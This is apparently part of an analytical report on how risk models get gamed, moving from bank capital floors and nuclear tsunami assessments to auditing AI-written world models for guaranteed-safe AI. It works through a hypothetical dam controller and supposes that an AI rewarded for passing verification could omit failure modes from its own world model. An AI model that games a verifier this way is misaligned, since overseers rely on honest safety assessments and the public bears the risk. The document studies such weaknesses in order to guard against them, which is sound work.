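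Some reliefs last until the end of 2032, and the law allows extensions of up to four more years. One of them lets banks' own estimates back into the floor. A loan to a company without an external credit rating normally has a standard risk weight of 100%, but the bank may use 65% when calculating the floor if it estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. With the floor at its full 72.5%, a €10 million loan then adds €4.7 million to the floor instead of €7.25 million. A bank restricted by the floor therefore has a strong reason to estimate 0.5% for a borrower whose PD is 0.6%. Supervisors could look for this by counting the PDs just below the limit.

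The European Commission consulted in 2026 on whether to extend the reliefs, make them permanent or change the 72.5% output floor. France's supervisor wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). Making the reliefs permanent would lower requirements by 2033 more than the other options would (Walker, *Rewriting the output floor*, 2026). The European Banking Authority aimed to advise on future revisions before the end of the year (Wilkes, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*, 2026).

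Britain published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, with the floor rising in steps until 1 January 2030, according to KPMG.

The United States, by contrast, proposed in March 2026 to remove most of the largest banks' own credit-risk models from the capital rules, leaving internal models mainly for trading. Arnal and Lannoo point out that a floor under models has little purpose once the models are gone, so the proposal is no precedent for Europe while it keeps them. On 1 December the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the board should finalise the rules that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026). The proposal would prevent a bank from tilting its PDs to lower its capital requirement, but it would also discard what the bank knows about its borrowers. A riskier loan would again need no more capital than a safer one with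 the same standard risk weight. Basel I had the same fault, which led regulators to accept banks' models.

### Reports from insiders

The people who built the model know which results they discarded and why. Comparing numbers cannot reveal this, and without it there is often no way to tell a deliberate search for a favourable result from motivated judgement.

At Hamaoka, though, insiders' objections achieved nothing. The NRA acted only after a tip from outside the company, more than six years after the first objection. TEPCO's tsunami engineers also lost their argument inside the company, and the public heard their account in court seven years after the accident. In both companies the objections went to managers who wanted the convenient result. Insiders need protection from retaliation and a direct way to reach the regulator.

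The tip about Hamaoka was also not enough by itself. The company admitted the selection only after the NRA had asked for the contractor's original reports. If the contractor had not kept them, the NRA would have had only an accusation that the company could plausibly deny.

Insiders are less help when nobody thinks anything is wrong. The German banks' PDs may have been too low because many loan officers each left out a few unfavourable opinions of borrowers. An officer who did this once or twice had nothing to report. The pattern appeared only when researchers analysed thousands of loans together, using the central bank's register.

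## Auditing the assumptions of world models written by AI

A bank supervisor or nuclear regulator can question the people who built a model, but regulators may soon also receive safety models written by AI systems. Some researchers want to rely heavily on such models because they hope to prove mathematically that a powerful AI system is safe to use, and the proof has to start from a model of the world.

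### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out this approach. They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance about a very capable AI system, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour and conditions may change once the system is in use. A guaranteed safe system would come with a number, such as an upper limit on the yearly chance of serious harm. Three components produce it:

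- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally by producing a proof that other people can check.

No action of the AI system takes effect until the verifier has approved it. Each component can be more or less rigorous. The weakest verifiers run a few ad hoc tests, while the strongest produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale from 0 to 5:

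| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design of the system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes existing human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
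| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. This may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a computer program that people could read. They would place such a model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They also want regulators and the public to be able to challenge its assumptions, as regulators can in industries where a developer must list every premise of its risk calculation.

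### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the verifier proves that, in the world model, an AI system causes harm with probability at most $p$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In the real world, the proof then supports only

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le p+\varepsilon$$

The verifier can establish $p$ but not $\varepsilon$, because it takes the model as given. If $p$ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is below about 1%. The true chance may be much smaller, since a wrong model may not lead to harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound for a system that acts in $n$ steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality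 with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

Their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier can't check that it does. Like TEPCO's missing earthquake, an event outside the model can't change the result, however dangerous it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already hacked formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Such an attack can succeed even if the proof contains no errors, as long as the proof assumes that the hardware works as designed. Proofs can be very useful when their assumptions hold. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

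Improving a model's predictions does not solve the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. One reason, according to *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), is that adjusting a model's probabilities to match the data can't make up for a missing variable or a wrong structure.

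### How much of this AI already does

AI systems can already write world models that run. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for formal models listing the participants, their possible actions and the consequences. The researchers had written their own reference model for each of nine simple games. Each AI modelled each of these games three times, giving 135 attempts.

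All but one of the 135 models passed a strict check that the program ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The usual fault was adding things. For example, in a bidding game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 produced a model with four, although the instructions ruled out invented bids.

In more open-ended situations, four of the five AIs mostly left things out. The AIs also differed in whether they included random events. Of the 11 valid models from Claude Opus 5 that the researchers compared, 10 contained random events, while only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did. A safety model without random events can't give the probability that a part fails.

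These scores measure agreement with one reference, but a different model of the same game can also be reasonable. The researchers turned off the AIs' extended reasoning for the games, so the results may understate what the AIs can do. The study shows that a program can pass every technical check and still describe a different situation from the one its user meant. It did not test for gaming, since no AI had a reason to prefer one answer.

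Some AI agents now write a world model and then learn from it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), an agent accepts its own model if the program runs and satisfies certain rules on a set of test cases. Criticism from a second AI is optional. The agent then trains on examples whose answers come from that model. These answers are exact only "relative to that world", so if an error in the model produces a wrong answer, the agent still trains on it as correct.

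Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public effort that the sources describe, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems, but it cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI would probably gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's modelling languages are for teams of humans "and, later, AI systems".

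The programme has also moved away from physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on them and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. First-round projects continue, including one that models drug supply chains. Software is easier to start with because its designers decide most of what can happen inside it. There seems to be no public case yet of a regulator relying on an AI-written world model for something like a dam.

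### A dam controller that passes

A hypothetical dam has two gates, which an automatic controller opens when the reservoir rises. The safety specification limits the chance of water flowing over the top to 1 in 100,000 a year. The controller always gives the right command, and one working gate is enough to prevent overflow, so the dam overtops only if an extreme inflow arrives when neither gate works.

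An extreme inflow has a yearly probability $f$ of 0.005. Each gate fails to open with probability $q=0.02$, and a share $\beta$ of a tenth of these failures hit both gates at once, for instance because the same debris blocks them. A power loss disables both gates with probability $r=0.001$. Ignoring tiny overlaps, the yearly chance of overtopping is

$$P=f\left[\beta q+\big((1-\beta)q\big)^2+r\right]=0.005\,(0.002+0.000324+0.001)=1.66\times10^{-5}$$

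This is about 1.7 in 100,000, so the verifier rejects the controller.

Suppose an AI writes the world model and makes four defensible choices. It estimates the inflow from a drier stretch of the records, which gives 0.002. It takes the gates' failure rate from the manufacturer's tests, which gives 0.015. It leaves out power loss because the dam has a backup generator. It treats the gates as independent because they have separate motors.

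| Choice | Overtopping per 100,000 years | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 1.66 | Fail |
| Inflow of 0.002 | 0.66 | Pass |
| Gate failure of 0.015 | 1.34 | Fail |
| No power loss | 1.16 | Fail |
| Independent gates | 0.70 | Pass |
| All four | 0.045 | Pass |

With all four choices, the calculation reduces to $0.002\times0.015^2$, or 4.5 in 10 million. The proof is correct, and the stated risk is 37 times lower than before.

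Multiplying the separate effects would give only about a tenfold reduction. The choices reinforce each other because leaving out power loss barely lowers the estimated risk while shared gate failures remain in the model, and vice versa. Once both are left out, the dam in the model can overtop only if two unrelated failures coincide.

An author who wanted approval would not need to make all four changes. Of the 16 possible combinations, 13 pass. For example, changing only the gates' failure rate and the power supply is enough, although neither change is enough alone.

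Safety engineers know the danger of assuming independence. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two backup components each fail at most once in $n$ uses, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses, provided their failures are independent. For the dam, $n$ is 50, so the rule gives 1 in 2,500. If a tenth of failures are shared, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 430, not counting power loss.

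### Measures for checking the assumptions

Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, observes that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully. Six measures could help, but the dam example shows a weakness in each.

The author could submit a register of assumptions, showing the result under each alternative. For the dam, this works badly if the register changes only one assumption at a time. Starting from the model with all four choices, a reviewer would get 0.11 in 100,000 after restoring the higher inflow, 0.08 after restoring the higher gate failure rate, 0.25 after restoring power loss and 0.34 after restoring shared failures. All four results pass, so the approval looks robust. Restoring any two together gives at most 0.84, which also passes. The controller stops passing only when the reviewer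 restores the inflow, the shared failures and at least one of the other two.

A register should therefore show combinations as well. Twenty assumptions with two options each have about a million combinations, which a computer could run for a small model but perhaps not for a large one. A register also contains only the alternatives that somebody thought of, so it will have no entry for the power supply if the AI never considered it.

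With logs of every draft and run, a regulator could check whether the author tried other versions and what results they gave. Ammann wants the programme's tools to preserve abandoned branches and dead ends as well as successful work. Such a record would have helped at Hamaoka, where the company's submission left out the rejected simulations. But an AI can produce far more drafts than anyone can read, so a regulator would need another AI to search them. The logs would also miss any experiments the owner ran on a different computer before bringing only the chosen instructions to the logged one, and any alternatives the AI weighed without writing them down. Logs are more trustworthy if an outside party runs the system and keeps the files.

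Another measure is to fix the assumptions before anyone sees the results. The owner and regulator would agree on the flood records, failure rates and list of events before running the verifier. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposite beliefs gave almost the same estimates before they had seen any results, which suggests that this could help. It is less useful when people can easily predict how each choice will affect the result, such as that a lower inflow will make a dam look safer. A strict rule would also stop people from correcting mistakes they discover later, so it is better to allow changes but require the results under both the original and the revised assumptions.

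A regulator could also commission rival models from authors who don't see each other's work. If one model includes power loss and the others don't, the regulator can see the omission. Djaffal and colleagues' results suggest that the models would often disagree even if no author had biased their model, so a difference alone would not show gaming. Comparing the models also takes work, because two authors may divide the same situation into different states and events. The regulator could ask each author for a plain list of the ways the dam could fail, which would be easier to compare than the programs.

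Instead of choosing one model, the verifier could check a whole set of them and approve the controller only if it passes in the worst. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set, the condition is

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Pr_M(\text{overtopping})\le 10^{-5}$$

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict. The world model lists a range of things people might do, and the verifier has to check all of them. For the dam, if the set includes both options for each of the four choices, the worst case is 1.7 in 100,000, so the controller fails verification. The world model's author gains nothing by preferring the convenient options, because the verifier also checks the others.

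Using the worst case from a set of models shifts the argument to which models belong in the set. Suppose a cautious regulator doubles the highest inflow probability, the share of joint failures and the chance of power loss, and raises the gates' failure rate to 0.03. The worst case becomes 8.6 in 100,000, and the owner may have to build another gate to guard against a combination that nobody thinks likely. If the regulator narrows the set to avoid this, the author's preferences matter again. And if every model in the set leaves out the same event, the worst case leaves it out too.

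The last measure is monitoring in use, which checks whether the system's surroundings still behave as the model predicts. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have approved for certain conditions. If visibility worsens, the car has to notice and work out what this means for safe driving. Zou adds that current world models often leave such operating assumptions outside the model, so a monitor may have nothing to compare its readings with.

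At the dam, staff could test both gates every month. Under the original assumptions, there is about a one in three chance that both gates fail together in at least one test over ten years. Under the submitted model the chance is under 3%, so a single joint failure would be a strong warning. But even if the original assumptions are right, there is about a two in three chance that ten years would pass without one. Staff would learn even less from monitoring the inflow, for the same reason that backtesting is weak for rare floods.

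A monitor also needs a safe response when it finds a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, and call for a trustworthy backup system. The dam's backup would have to work without the power supply that the model left out.

### Whether anyone can write a good enough model

All these measures assume that a careful author could write an adequate model, which Andrew Dickson doubts. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

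Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proofs of biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists still can't account for about 40% of human RNA. He welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Ammann, who co-wrote the framework and directs the ARIA programme, replies that the model has to be sound but not exact, meaning that it must allow for whatever really happens. A dam model can be sound without predicting next week's inflow if it sets a correct upper limit on it. Ammann therefore wants modelling languages that can express probabilities and also complete ignorance about a quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model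 at least lets others see and challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model.

This is a good answer to Dickson's point about inexact data, since an author can make the range for the inflow wide enough to cover the uncertainty without knowing the true value. It is less convincing about missing events, because an author can't include a power failure that nobody thought of. Someone also has to know enough about the world to judge whether a range is wide enough.

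The same difficulty arises in biology. Supporters of the approach suggest that a safety check on a new virus could test whether any of its proteins might let it into a human cell, and reject every virus for which the answer is unclear, without simulating the whole body. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it errs on the side of caution. The check is sound only if the virus can't do harm except by entering a cell in one of the modelled ways, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that biologists don't know enough to be sure of such assumptions.

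The two sides partly agree. The critics accept formal proofs for software, which the ARIA programme has made its priority. Ammann says that in fields such as climate and epidemiology, the aim may have to change from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. The dam falls between software and these fields. Engineers understand gates and motors well and have long experience of how they fail, so a nearly complete list of failures is a reasonable goal. There is much less reason to expect such a list for a system that deals with the public.

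### Where an AI author differs from a company

Banks and carmakers had money at stake, and researchers found some of the best evidence of gaming by checking whether errors were larger when the firm had more to gain. An AI author may gain nothing from a low estimate, and then its errors can't be linked to its own profits. The company that runs the AI still has an interest in the estimate, and can pass that interest on to the AI through a hint in its instructions.

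Training could also give an AI something like a stake in whether a design passes verification. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple says that AI companies could train models on his programme's proof tools, and that a proof checker would be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true if someone else sets the assumptions. But if the AI also writes the world model, and training rewards it whenever its design passes, it can earn the reward more easily by leaving the power supply out of the model than by designing a better controller. It would not need to intend to deceive anyone. The simplest precaution is to have one AI design the controller and a different AI, which is not rewarded when the design passes, write the model.

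An AI can also try far more variants than a team of engineers, but the extra variants add relatively little. If the estimates are independent and the author picks the lowest, going from 20 candidates to a million raises the expected tilt only from 1.9 to 4.9 standard deviations. At the dam, four obvious choices were enough. Trying more variants helps more with complicated models, where an author can't see in advance which combination of assumptions will pass and has to search for it.

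When an AI writes a risk model, the regulator can run the same AI again to see whether it makes the same assumptions. No one could test TEPCO's engineers this way after they left out an earthquake in 2002. The regulator could repeat the original instructions 99 times and see how unusual the submitted result is, as with Miao and colleagues' m-value. If the submitted result is lower than all 99, the company probably picked it from many runs or used different instructions.

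Reruns need the same version of the AI, the full instructions and the same source documents, so the company would have to keep all of them, and the AI's developer would have to keep the old version available. The results also vary for no apparent reason. Djaffal and colleagues sent identical requests with randomness set to zero, and all three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of 45 combinations of AI and game. A regulator would therefore learn very little from one rerun. Reruns also can't reveal an event that the AI leaves out every time.

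A second AI could look for that kind of omission, but it may have learned from the same books and websites as the first. The arithmetic is the same as for the gates. Suppose each of three AI systems has a 20% chance of overlooking the power supply. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If a tenth of the oversights are common to all of them, the figure rises to about 2.6%:

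$$0.1\times0.2+(0.9\times0.2)^3=0.020+0.006=0.026$$

Adding more auditors of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%. Human auditors also share blind spots, as the committee behind the 2002 tsunami method showed, but there are many schools of engineering and only a few leading AI developers.

It is unclear how large the shared part is for AI. In Djaffal and colleagues' study, the average match with the reference ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across games, but only from 0.17 to 0.50 across AI systems. The five systems evidently tended to have trouble with the same games. Djaffal and colleagues think those games probably allow several reasonable models. The scores can't be used to tell whether the systems made the same mistakes.

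Researchers could measure this more directly with real accidents that happened after the AI systems' training ended. They would describe each plant as it was before its accident to several AI systems, ask each system to list ways the plant could fail, and count how often all of them missed the actual cause. Giving human engineers the same task would show whether they catch what the AI systems miss.
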